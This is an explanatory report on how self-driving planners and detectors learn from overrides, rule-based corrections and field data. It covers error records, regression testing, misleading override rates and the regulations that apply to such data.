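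Comparisons on the hard set help show where the improvement came from. Extra training on human recordings of the same scenarios raised the score by only 0.1 points, so exposure to the scenes was not enough. Labels that always steered the car back towards the human's path brought the score to 67.3 after two rounds, but it then fell to 63.6. When the planner trained on R2LPL's labels without a memory of earlier corrections or human recordings mixed in, it reached 79.5 in the fourth round and dropped to 76.2 in the fifth. Gong and colleagues attribute this drop to forgetting. A correct label may therefore need to stay in the training data long after the planner first learns from it.

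Like the collision-only rule, the first round made the planner too cautious. Its collision score improved from 75.6 to 91.4 while its progress score fell from 94.8 to 74.7. Later rounds restored most of the progress.

The labels also depend on the quality of the scoring rules, as Gong and colleagues acknowledge. These rules reward several qualities that also determine the nuPlan score, including safety, progress and comfort, so part of the gain may come from learning what the test measures. In the best of ten rounds, the planner scored 86.5 on the hard set, slightly above the human driver's 86.0. This difference more likely reflects a limit of the score than better driving.

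### Takeovers and scores from people

When a person takes over, the label can come from that person's own driving, as in HG-DAgger. Gong and colleagues list several related methods that use other signals to guide the correction. SafeDAgger uses a safety classifier, and EnsembleDAgger uses uncertainty estimates. All these methods need a person or system that can supply valid labels during the drive, which is hard to arrange for a large fleet.

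These labels are independent of the planner and cover situations that its mistakes produced, so they can break an error feedback loop. But they exist only where the person noticed a problem. A car without a driver has no such takeovers, and a remote operator who answers a question may give only a one-word answer, like the agent who was wrong about the school bus.

Wayve's 2018 experiment rewarded distance driven without a takeover, so nobody had to specify the right steering angle. This reward also encouraged the car to keep moving, which the collision-only version of LfM did not. But a takeover ends the run whether the driver intervenes to prevent a crash or because the ride is uncomfortable, and the reward doesn't distinguish between the two. The model also needs many runs to learn which of its decisions caused the problem.

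People can also score a bad action without replacing it. In *ReNeg and Backseat Driver*, Beck, Littman and Papakipos (2019) consider it wasteful to erase bad actions and difficult to replace them, because it is hard to judge the right steering angle without feeling its effect on the car. In their method, a person drives both well and badly, and a critic turns a separate wheel in the direction the car should have steered more. Software converts the critic's input into a score f between −1 and 1. If the car is steering left, the score is positive when the critic wants somewhat more left and negative when the critic wants the car to steer right.

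The loss for each example is

f (θ − θ̂)²,

where θ is the recorded steering angle and θ̂ the network's answer. A positive score pulls the answer towards the recorded angle and a negative score pushes it away. This extends the weighting of overridden cases to values below zero.

Beck and colleagues collected 20 minutes of good driving and 40 minutes of deliberately poor driving, in which the car swerved or moved to the side of the road and back. They trained one network on both and another on only the good driving, then measured how long each could follow a lane in a simulator before crashing or leaving the road. Over three training runs, the network trained on both lasted more than 1.5 times as long. Training on only the good driving amounts to discarding the bad, so the experiment compares the two approaches directly, although it covers only one simple task and the bad driving came from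 a person rather than the network.

Negative examples can easily have too much influence. Suppose that the data for one situation contain a good example with angle 0 and score 1, and a bad example with angle −1 and score −g. The total loss is

θ̂² − g (θ̂ + 1)²,

which is smallest at θ̂ = g/(1 − g) when g is below 1. With g at 0.2 the network steers to 0.25, and with g at 0.5 it steers to 1, the end of the range. From g = 1 upwards, the loss has no minimum and keeps pushing the answer away from the bad example. Beck and colleagues identify this problem and include a setting that reduces the weight of negative scores.

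A detector with only two possible answers doesn't have this problem. For steering, speed or path choice, developers need either good examples to balance the bad ones or a set of valid alternatives, as in LfM.

### Using an override to find better data

An override can be useful even if nobody trusts the correction enough to train on it. A patent abstract, reposted as DRIVE's *Active Learning on Fallback Data* (2024), describes a system that runs a trained driving model in simulation with a fallback layer that detects failures. When this layer detects a failure, the system identifies the event that caused it, selects similar examples from an existing collection of data and trains the model further on those. The abstract gives no evidence that the design works or that any company uses it.

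In this design, the fallback layer determines what to search for, but the labels can come from elsewhere, which makes a faulty rule much less harmful. If the 25 needless stops in the rain lead the search to archived images of green lights with a lorry in the junction, and annotators have labelled those images correctly, the detector is trained on more examples of green lights. The developer wastes some effort but adds no false labels, whereas relabelling the stops would have added 25.

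The method works only if the collection contains similar cases with independent labels, and these are scarce in the conditions where the detector is weakest. If the search compares images using the detector's internal description of each one, an image of a red light hidden by a wet lens may most closely resemble images of junctions with no traffic light, and the search will return the wrong examples. Searching by lens condition, weather and map position would avoid this.

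### Whether the planner comes to depend on the rule

A planner that trains behind a rule-based layer may learn to leave difficult decisions to that layer. This happened in the earlier example with the naive tuple, where the planner learned to propose driving on at every obscured junction because the rule stopped the car whenever necessary. For the car as a whole, this is the best policy as long as the rule never fails.

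It can remain the preferred policy even if the rule sometimes fails. If the rule catches a share h of the cross traffic, and every missed case leads to a collision in the simulator, the average value of proposing to drive on is

½ × 10 + ½ × [4h − 1,000(1 − h)].

When h is above about 99.4%, this exceeds the 4 points for stopping. With a rule that catches 90%, the planner would have enough collisions to learn to stop by itself. A more reliable rule can therefore produce a planner that depends on it more, which is dangerous if a radar fault later disables the rule.

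The quadrotor results suggest that the training method affects this dependence. Learners trained with the adaption penalty had the lowest intervention rate, meaning the check had to reject fewer of their proposed actions. In general, Krasowski and colleagues found that fewer interventions often came with higher reward. But the safety layer stayed active throughout, so the intervention rates don't show how the learners would have performed without it.

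Masking could create a stronger dependence, because the learner never has to reject an unsafe action by itself. In the Q-learning version, the update considers only the safe actions in the next situation, so the learner doesn't learn to rate unsafe actions low and might choose one without the mask.

Training with a safety layer still has advantages. In the benchmark, learners with one performed better at the start and improved at least as fast as the others. But Krasowski and colleagues note that a learner without protection may sometimes gain a better understanding of the system by trying unsafe actions. In a driving simulator, where collisions hurt nobody, developers could combine both approaches by switching the safety layer off for part of the training.

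R2LPL offers some evidence that a planner can learn from corrections instead of depending on them. Rules supplied many of its labels, but Gong and colleagues ran the planner without any rule-based correction of its output, so the higher scores reflect the planner's own performance. The most direct test would be to train a planner behind an active correction layer and then remove the layer, but none of the driving experiments above did this.

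A detector trained on labels gains no reward from the rule, but the developer may still select one that depends on it. Suppose the rule decides the outcome at 90% of junctions and is wrong at 1% of those. One candidate detector misses 5% of red lights everywhere. Another misses 20% at the junctions the rule covers and 4% at the rest. The whole car makes errors at 1.4% of junctions with the first detector and 1.3% with the second, so a developer who compares only whole-car results will release the second. If the radar then fails and the rule stops working, the error rate rises to 18.4%, compared with 5% with the first detector.

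## Error records, and tests that show whether a mistake has returned

An old mistake can also return without showing up in whole-car results. To notice it, engineers need a record that stores the detector's output separately from what the car did. An *error record* has separate fields for the proposed output, the correction, the source of the correction and the later verdict, so engineers can keep a mistake on file without using it as a label.

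### A record of the missed red light

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Camera frames and radar tracks from 20 seconds before the stop to 5 seconds after it; map position; heavy rain; wet lens |
| Versions | Detector 14, planner 14, rule set 6 |
| Proposed output | Detector: no red light (probability of red 0.3). Planner: drive on |
| Executed output | Stop at the line |
| Trigger | Radar track crossing the planned path |
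| Corrected by | Rule-based layer, with no human involved |
| Later verdict | Light was red, according to an annotator who used frames from before the lens got wet. Detector wrong; planner reasonable given the detector's report; rule right to stop the car |
| Permitted use | Test only |

An error record has to include the raw images and radar data, because engineers can test a new detector only by running it on what the old one received. A summary such as "missed red light, rain" is enough to count errors but not to test a detector. The record also needs version numbers, so that engineers can tell whether ten similar records come from one old weakness or from a new release. The rules that trigger a record need their own version number, because changing them changes which mistakes are recorded.

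The verdict starts empty, and the override can't fill it because the radar rule doesn't identify the light's colour. An annotator should supply the verdict without seeing the detector's output, and the record should name the evidence for it. If the lens was wet throughout and no other source gives the colour, the verdict is "unknown".

Permitted use can be set to "train", "test only" or "exclude". A new record should start as "exclude", and the training software should take labels only from the verdict field, so that a record no annotator reaches does no harm. The setting must cover every frame in which the detector missed the light, not just the moment of the override, and must apply to copies that other teams use. It can differ between components. For example, a record of a late, hard stop may be good training data for the detector, with the label "red light", but bad training data for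 a planner that should have braked earlier.

Frames from one approach to a junction look almost alike, so engineers should put all the frames from an event in either the training set or the test set. If they split the frames between the two, the new detector can pass the test by memorizing a nearly identical training image.

### What happens to the record during an update

Suppose annotators confirm 90 misses like this one. The developer trains Detector 15 on 60 of them and keeps the other 30 for testing, including the record above. On that record's stored images, Detector 15 gives a red light a probability of 0.8. The cut-off is 0.5, so it passes the test for that record.

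To train detector 16, the developer adds a large batch of self-labelled data from a rainy city. The probability on the same images falls to 0.45, so the mistake has returned. In a simulation of the whole junction, the car still stops because the radar rule still works, so the collision count doesn't change.

One failed record could be due to chance, but if 20 of the 30 test records fail, engineers have good reason to look for a common cause. They can retrain detector 16 without the new batch. If most of the records then pass, the batch caused the errors. If the batch's labels also repeat earlier misses, the engineers have found an error feedback loop.

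### How scores can rise while driving gets worse

A self-labelled test set can be badly misleading. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 rainy passes, 500 of them with red lights, and uses the released detector's outputs as labels. That detector missed 100 of the red lights, so 100 labels are wrong. Engineers have a candidate, trained on extra annotated images, that misses only 20 red lights, all of them among those 100. The candidate is right in 98% of cases but scores 92%, because it disagrees with 80 of the false labels.

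The engineers then train the candidate further on the fleet's self-labelled logs. The candidate now misses the same 100 lights as the released detector, plus 10 more. Its test score rises to 99%, but its true accuracy falls to 89%.

Correct labels don't prevent this if the test measures something other than driving. *ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) updated two learned planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, on expert driving from the nuPlan dataset. The data came in seven batches, grouped by type of scenario. After the updates, the study measured how far each planned path was from the recorded one (the open-loop error) and how well the planner drove in 20-second simulations (the closed-loop score, from 0 to 1).

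The group either updated all of a planner's parameters or froze them and trained adapters, which are small added networks. In some runs, the group kept 512 samples from each earlier batch in the training data. The table gives results from the main run. Its last column counts how many of the 56 scenarios the planner passed before the updates and failed afterwards ("lost"), and the reverse ("gained").

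| Planner and update | Open-loop error (metres) | Closed-loop score | Lost / gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF, all parameters | 3.56 → 5.49 | 0.528 → 0.258 | 19 / 4 |
| PlanTF, adapters | 3.56 → 4.84 | 0.528 → 0.378 | 12 / 4 |
| PlanTF, adapters and old samples | 3.56 → 3.03 | 0.528 → 0.454 | 9 / 5 |
| Diffusion Planner, adapters | 2.98 → 11.17 | 0.823 → 0.318 | 28 / 2 |
| Diffusion Planner, adapters and old samples | 2.98 → 3.84 | 0.823 → 0.828 | 1 / 2 |

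In the third row, the planner's error fell by 15% while its simulated driving got worse. The decline in driving in that one run is small enough to be chance, but PlanTF's closed-loop score fell in all 12 runs, even though its open-loop error improved in 6 of them. On a larger panel of 720 scenarios, every updated planner the group evaluated scored below the version it was meant to replace.

In this run, the old samples prevented a collapse in Diffusion Planner's score. With the batches in reverse order, the score fell only to 0.776 with adapters alone, so the benefit of the old samples depends on the order of the updates.

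*ContinualDrive* shows that an ordinary update on correct labels can bring back old mistakes. A returned mistake is a reason to investigate the labels, but it is not by itself evidence that they were wrong. The study did not involve an error feedback loop, because its labels came from expert drivers. The researchers simulated the sequence of updates by dividing up an existing dataset, and they trained the starting version of PlanTF themselves.

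The choice of comparison can also hide such a loss. A common measure of forgetting compares the final model with the same model just after it learned each batch. For PlanTF, this measure showed no detectable change because the loss was already present at the earlier point, but a comparison with the released version showed the loss.

A developer also needs to compare each release with a fixed, older release. If each release misses two more red lights out of 500 than the one before, the difference looks like noise every time, but after ten releases the detector misses 20 more.

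### A fixed test set with independent labels

The simplest safeguard is a fixed set of scenes labeled by people who haven't seen the system's output. It should contain random passes from each important condition as well as known errors, and nobody should train on it. *Alteron* (2026), a tool for testing text classifiers, stores its test set with a hash, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if the contents do. This would also suit a driving test set, where someone might "correct" a label to match the new detector.

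Tests for rare conditions need many examples. A detector that misses 2% of red lights in rain will miss 10 out of 500 on average, but chance typically moves that number by about 3. A rise to 3%, or 15 misses, is hard to distinguish from luck. With 5,000 lights, the same rise would be from 100 misses to 150, which would be clear. Engineers can detect smaller differences by testing two versions on the same images and looking at the ones on which the versions disagree.

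A fixed test set also becomes less useful over time. New cameras produce images that differ from those in the set, and a developer who chooses among hundreds of candidates by their score on one set will eventually favour versions that happen to suit it. Adding new scenes helps, provided the developer still reports results on the old ones separately.

### Replaying every past error

Engineers can replay a detector's past errors with little effort by running the new version on the stored images and comparing its outputs with the verdicts. Replaying a planner's errors requires a closed-loop simulation.

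Replaying stored errors can make a new version look better than it is, because the old version failed every stored case by definition. For example, an old detector might miss 100 of 200 blurred red lights, and a new detector might also miss 100, only 50 of which are the same. On the 100 stored errors, the score would rise from 0 to 50 correct, but the new detector would be no better overall because it would miss 50 lights that the old one recognised.

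Software researchers call such a case a *negative flip*. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), a paper on language models, defines the negative flip rate as

P(new version wrong | old version right).

In the example, this is 50 out of 100. The paper found no universal signal for predicting which answers will flip, so a developer can't safely skip the test and rely on the new model's confidence. The archive has to include the old version's successes as well as its errors.

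An average can improve even when flips occur. The last row of the *ContinualDrive* table has two gains and one loss, and the lost scenario might be the one that matters most. In a small trial with text classifiers, *Alteron* also found that a version could perform better overall but fail more often on inputs that should have kept the same answer. Its updates included retraining, distillation and quantisation, which stores a model's parameters less precisely to save memory. Quantisation caused only one of the flagged failures. Driving developers who use distillation should test the small model as well as the large one it was trained to imitate.

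Replaying a single recording tests the new version only on that recording. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) describes a way to test the underlying weakness. The method starts from a failure that another tool has found in driving software, identifies a pattern in the cause, and generates related scenarios. Engineers can rerun these scenarios after each update. For the red light, they might vary the amount of water on the lens, the height of the signal and the distance at which it first becomes visible.

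The method also separates a repeated symptom from a repeated cause. If the new detector recognises the light but the planner drives on anyway, the car makes the same visible mistake for a different reason, so more wet-lens images would not help.

The simulator's settings can affect a test's result. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026), which concerns learned models that predict how a scene will develop, runs each test under four configurations and flags the test if a revision passes it under fewer configurations than before. For example, it would flag a red-light case that used to pass under all four and now passes under three. The paper treats a flag as a reason to inspect the case, not as proof of a fault.

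### Testing with the rule switched off

If engineers score only the whole car, a rule-based layer can still mask mistakes in these tests. To expose those mistakes, they need to run the planner in simulation twice, once with the layer on and once with it off. They can score the detector directly on images.

In the earlier thousand rainy passes, the detector missed 100 red lights and the rule caught 90 of those misses. If every uncaught miss leads the car through the junction, the car runs 10 red lights with the rule on and 100 with it off. The next release might have a worse detector that misses 120 and a better rule that catches 114. The car would then run 6 red lights with the rule on, 40% fewer than before, and 120 with it off, 20% more. Both results are useful because the first describes the car that passengers will ride in and the second describes what happens if the radar fails.

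This test should be run in a simulator, and its results are only as reliable as the simulated sensors. If artificial rain falls past the camera without blurring the lens, the detector will pass without being tested on a blurred lens. Engineers can check the simulation by running the old detector on a simulated version of a recorded failure. If the old detector doesn't fail there too, the simulation is missing the cause.

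### Why a falling override rate is ambiguous

The override rate is attractive as a measure because the fleet produces it for free. In the thousand rainy passes, the rule stepped in 115 times, a rate of 11.5%. Here are two ways in which the next release could bring that down to 4.3%:

| | Before | Better detector | Weaker rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red lights the detector missed | 100 | 20 | 100 |
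| Misses the rule caught | 90 | 18 | 34 |
| Needless stops | 25 | 25 | 9 |
| Override rate | 11.5% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Red lights the car ran | 10 | 2 | 66 |

The rule could weaken without anyone editing it, for example if new radar software drops faint tracks. The override rate would then fall, just as it would if the detector had improved. It would also fall if the detector had learned to copy the rule's needless stops.

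Weather alone can change the overall rate. If the rate is 11.5% in rain and 1% in dry weather, and rain accounts for a fifth of all passes, the fleet's average is 3.1%. In a drier month, with rain on a twentieth of passes, the average drops to about 1.5% with the same software. Developers should report the rate separately for each condition, along with the number of passes behind it.

To find the cause of a fall in overrides, engineers can run old and new components in combination on the same recordings. The detector is the cause if the new detector with the old rule gives 43 overrides, and the rule is the cause if the old detector with the new rule does. Engineers can also test the rule directly by feeding it false reports of "no red light" in simulated scenes with cross traffic and counting how often it intervenes. An annotator still has to check a sample of passes without overrides, because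 the 66 red lights in the last column produced none.

### Updating the failure detector from field data

Some systems have a learned monitor that warns of trouble before a rule would have to act. *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Tonella, 2022) studies how to update such a monitor with field data. The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. Because it trains on images of normal driving, a poor reconstruction suggests that the scene is unfamiliar and that the driving model may fail.

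The monitor raised many false alarms in ordinary conditions because some normal scenes were rare in its training data. The driving model often handled these scenes well, so Stocco and Tonella used its behaviour to select data for retraining. They counted an alarm as probably false if the car stayed near the centre of the lane or the driving model showed little uncertainty. Retraining then gave more weight to the images that the monitor reconstructed badly.

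They tested the method on three tracks in the Udacity simulator, with a lane-keeping model that had learned from sunny driving. In the configuration they consider best, the average number of likely false alarms per track fell from 149 to 11. They then added increasingly heavy rain until the car left the road or crashed. Before retraining, the monitor predicted 73% of these failures three seconds ahead, and after retraining it predicted 91%.

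The monitor needs no labels for its images, so field data is convenient for updating it. Stocco and Tonella point out that the same data can't retrain the driving model without labels, and that a steering angle is hard to assign from an image. They suggest having a person drive through a simulated copy of the scene. This would provide an independent label but take extra work.

But the selection method can start a feedback loop in the monitor. Stocco and Tonella warn that if the car happens to behave reasonably in a scene that should count as abnormal, retraining may make the monitor less sensitive to similar scenes. They did not observe this in their experiments, where the failures were crashes and departures from the road. A missed red light is harder to detect, because a car can drive through an empty junction on red while centred in its lane and with little uncertainty in its planner.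 The method would then classify the monitor's alarm as false and retrain the monitor to treat wet-lens images as normal.

They also leave open how to regression-test a retrained monitor. The same kind of archive would work, with one fixed set of scenes in which the monitor must raise an alarm and another in which it must not.

### What laws and standards cover

No rule examined here specifically requires a developer to keep error records of this kind. Most cover crashes, failures and other events, and only some cover the data used to develop the next version.

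| Rule | Position in late 2026 | Training data or events |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15(4) | Doesn't apply directly to vehicles under EU type-approval | Feedback from outputs, which can include training data |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force, amended in March 2026 | Events and performance in service |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Objection period still open | Events, monitoring and safety management |
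| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Training data as well as operation |
| US crash-reporting order | Amended in 2025 | Events |
| US recall law | In force | Safety defects and their repair |

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) comes closest to describing the problem. Article 15(4) requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market to eliminate or reduce the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and to address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. A detector's false label that ends up in the next training set fits this description fairly well.

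The clause can influence future vehicle regulations, but it does not itself bind a robotaxi developer. Only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to vehicles covered by the EU's vehicle-approval laws, and Article 15 is not one of them. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when writing certain vehicle rules.

It is also unclear whether a centrally retrained system "continues to learn". According to a document on AI in vehicle safety systems, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, regulated systems do not learn incrementally in the field. Retraining creates a new version, which needs fresh validation and a controlled update under UN Regulation No. 156. On that reading, a fleet could repeat its mistakes from release to release even though no version learned after its approval. A regulator could reasonably read the clause more broadly, because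 the system's outputs still shape later versions.

The vehicle rules focus on safety in service. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended it in March. The original text defines in-service monitoring as collecting evidence on safety performance in the field, from the manufacturer and other sources. It also lists missed detections and rain among the possible causes of operational risk. The missed red light is therefore relevant to the safety assessment, even though the car stopped.

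On-board recording under these rules is much too sparse for error records. A footnote in the 2022 text recommends storage for 2,500 timestamps, to cover about six months of use. That suits occasional events such as activations and failures, but a detector that produces ten outputs a second would fill the storage in just over four minutes. The regulation also provides for an identifier for the approved software, which could supply part of a record's version field.

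The UN rules on automated driving follow a similar approach. According to UN News, they require audited safety management over a system's whole life, with continuous monitoring and reporting. Manufacturers must also report critical and significant occurrences, fit a data recorder, and submit a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is free from unreasonable risk. A meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* notes that the drafts rely on these processes more than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

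A manufacturer could explain in its safety case where its labels come from, and an auditor could ask about this. But the duties to record and report concern events on the road. If the detector misses a red light and the rule catches it, the miss may never count as a significant occurrence.

The UN forum passed these rules in June 2026, but not all of them bind manufacturers yet. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, countries have six months to object to Regulation No. 185. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object, so it can't enter into force before the end of January 2027. Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that the parallel global technical regulation takes effect through each country's own rule-making. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed amendments that include a recovery plan for fleet-level failures,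 according to GlobalAutoRegs. An error that retraining has spread to every car would be a good candidate for such a plan.

ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles that the International Organization for Standardization published in 2024, has one part on dataset requirements and dataset safety analysis, and another on measures during operation. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, the source of the "data flywheel" described earlier, builds its framework on this specification. A developer who follows it would have to consider how labels go wrong, so it is the most natural place for rules on permitted use. But the specification is voluntary unless a contract or a regulator makes it binding.

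In the United States, NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes in which an automated system was active shortly before impact, so it leaves out mistakes that end in a safe stop. Recall law covers more, because a manufacturer has to report and repair a safety defect even if nobody has been hurt, as in Waymo's school-bus recall. But a recall concerns the defect and its remedy, which a company can describe without disclosing how it labelled the incidents for the next release.

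On 31 July 2026, NHTSA asked for comments on a list of possible chapters for future guidance, including one on data monitoring, capture and reporting, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The comment period runs until July 2027.
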